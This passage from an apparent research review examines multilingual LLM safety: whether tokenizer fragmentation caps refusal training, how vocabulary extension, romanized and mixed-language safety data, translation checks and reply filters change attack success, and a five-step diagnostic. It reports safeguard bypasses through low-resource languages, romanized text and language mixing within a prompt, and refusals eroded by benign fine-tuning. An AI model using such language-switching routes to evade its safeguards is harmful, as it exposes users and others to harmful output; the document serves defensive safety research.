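*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* concludes that an inefficient tokenizer "permanently caps the safety potential of a language" and makes later safety training ineffective. The paper bases this on a comparison of six finished models and includes no training experiments.

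One of the six was Llama 3.1 8B, which Neuwinger and colleagues also trained. Llama 3's tokenizer needs 3.76 tokens per Nepali word, and before training Nepali had the highest attack success rate of all 59 languages, at 30.9%. After training, the rate was 3.5%, although the tokenizer was the same and the safety data contained no Nepali. The model did not achieve this by refusing more in fragmented languages, since after training it refused 5.0% of harmless prompts in the non-Latin scripts and 5.5% in the Latin ones.

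So fertility does not permanently cap refusals, at least for plain requests. A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Nepali and Amharic (3.6%) ended above Llama's average of 2.0%, but so did Estonian (4.3%) and Zulu (6.4%), which use Latin letters. Fragmentation may also limit how well the model understands Nepali, and refusal training does little to fix that. The paper measured agreement with users' opinions, which may respond to training differently.

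Two other methods change a model's weights but not its tokenizer. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports the largest gains in low-resource languages and in very small models. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) finds that a model is safer in less-resourced languages that share more of its internal safety pathways with high-resource ones, and focuses training on those pathways. If safety depends on shared pathways, that would explain why refusals learned in one language carry over to others.

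### A new vocabulary or more pretraining text

Both of these repairs require a lot of resources. Raj and colleagues used over a trillion tokens of further pretraining just to extend an existing vocabulary for Indian languages. More text in the language would address data scarcity directly, but for many languages that text does not exist.

Either repair could also raise attack success. Suppose a model understands a share $U_0$ of harmful requests before the repair and $U_1$ after it, and complies with shares $C_0$ and $C_1$ of those it understands. Harmful answers become rarer only if

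$$\frac{C_1}{C_0} < \frac{U_0}{U_1}$$

The nine models in *TukaBench* deflected 37.5% of the local Amharic prompts on average and complied with 25.3% of the rest, so 15.8% of the replies were harmful. If a better tokenizer cut deflection to 17.0%, the level for Hausa, and the models still complied with 25.3% of the remaining prompts, 21.0% of the replies would be harmful. Compliance would have to fall to 19.0% to keep the harmful share at 15.8%. Something similar may have happened between Grok-3 and Grok-4.3, when harmful answers in Amharic rose as deflections fell.

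Safety training does not always prevent this effect. Among the 177 combinations of model and language in the trial by Neuwinger and colleagues, attack success rose in only one, Olmo in Amharic, from 5.8% to 23.1%. Olmo's low starting rate probably reflects deflection, since its other very low rates were in Welsh, Armenian and Georgian, which an English-centred model is likely to handle poorly. The fine-tuning included many helpful answers as well as refusals, so it may have taught Olmo to answer in Amharic faster than it taught it to refuse. The 23.1% figure is uncertain because it may come from only 26 replies. At least one language in Olmo's results had fewer than 30 replies that the judge could score, and 6 out of 26 is 23.1%.

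Teaching a model a language can also weaken refusals it already has. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Ifebi et al., 2026), a review, reports that Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) made aligned models less safe by fine-tuning them on new or invented languages, using only harmless data. According to the review, they attribute this to the late layers learning to produce the new language at the expense of the representations that support refusal. A developer who extends the vocabulary or continues pretraining should therefore repeat the safety training afterwards, in every language.

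### Safety examples in romanized and mixed text

For languages that people type in two scripts, the safety-coverage account predicts that refusals learned in one script will only partly protect the other. Covering both scripts takes little effort, because a developer can romanize existing safety examples automatically. The best evidence is still the *BanglaShield* classifier, whose score on romanized Bengali more than doubled once its training prompts included romanized ones. A chat model might transfer more between scripts than this small classifier did. Neuwinger and colleagues' results list each language once, so they don't show whether refusals learned in Devanagari also cover romanized Hindi.

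Automatic romanization spells words more consistently than people do, so training on real messages, or on several spellings of each prompt, would match actual use better.

Evidence on mixed-language prompts is inconsistent. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites Song and colleagues (2025), who bypassed safeguards in 67% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4 by mixing languages within a prompt. In *TukaBench*, mixing English into Amharic prompts mostly reduced deflections and hardly changed the rate of harmful answers. Adding mixed-language prompts to safety training takes little enough effort to be worthwhile even if the problem is small.

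### Translating or converting the request first

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and translate each request into English for a separate safety check. This delays every request, and the check is only as reliable as the translation. If a translation turns a request to hot-wire a car into one to warm it, as happened in MultiJail, the check will let the request through.

Converting text to another script takes less computation than translating it, but it is safer to convert into the script that the safety data covers, even if that takes more tokens. In the *Minionese* tests, Llama refused almost no romanized Hindi requests, although romanizing Hindi lowers its token count on GPT-4's tokenizer and so should help if fragmentation explains the refusal gap. Serbian converts between scripts without loss, but fixed rules rarely recover the original text from romanized Bengali.

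A filter can also check the model's reply instead of the request, which avoids having to interpret a misspelled or romanized prompt. Atil and colleagues trained a small classifier on replies in ten languages and report that it detects unsafe replies effectively, although they found that defences work better for some languages and models than others.

Qin and colleagues use translation only during training. One copy of the model receives the harmful request in both the rare language and English, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in the rare language. A second copy receives only the rare-language request and learns to imitate the first. The method therefore needs no human-written refusals, and it adds no delay once the model is in use. They report better safety than the standard training methods, including in languages left out of training.

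### Diagnosing one language

The right repair depends on whether the model misunderstands harmful requests or understands them and complies. A developer can find out in five steps:

1. Collect harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones in English. Have native speakers translate them into the language, in each script people use and in mixed form.
2. Count tokens for each version and divide by the English count. Calculate the lowest fertility that the tokenizer's word-division rule allows, which requires no training.
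3. Ask the model to state the goal of each request in English, and have a native speaker check the answers. This measures comprehension separately from refusal.
4. Sample several replies to each request. Have native speakers label them as refused, harmful or deflected, then divide the harmful replies by the sum of harmful and refused ones to estimate compliance. If compliance is about 25%, estimating it to within 5 points takes about 290 replies that aren't deflections, or about 480 in total if the model deflects 40%.
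5. Compare comprehension and compliance with the English results and choose the repair from the table.

| Finding | Repair |
|---|---|
| Good comprehension, higher compliance than in English, in every script | Safety training in the language |
| Good comprehension, higher compliance in one script only | Safety examples in that script and in mixed text |
| Poor comprehension, plenty of text, fertility close to the floor set by the word-division rule | New word-division rule and vocabulary with further pretraining, then safety training |
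| Poor comprehension, little text | More text if it exists, then safety training; until then, a filter on replies |
| Poor comprehension in one script only | Conversion to the other script if little is lost, otherwise more text in the weak script, then safety training |

After the repair, the developer should rerun the same requests, including the harmless ones and the English ones. If deflections have fallen and harmful answers have risen, the model needs more safety training before release, even if its refusal rate has gone up.
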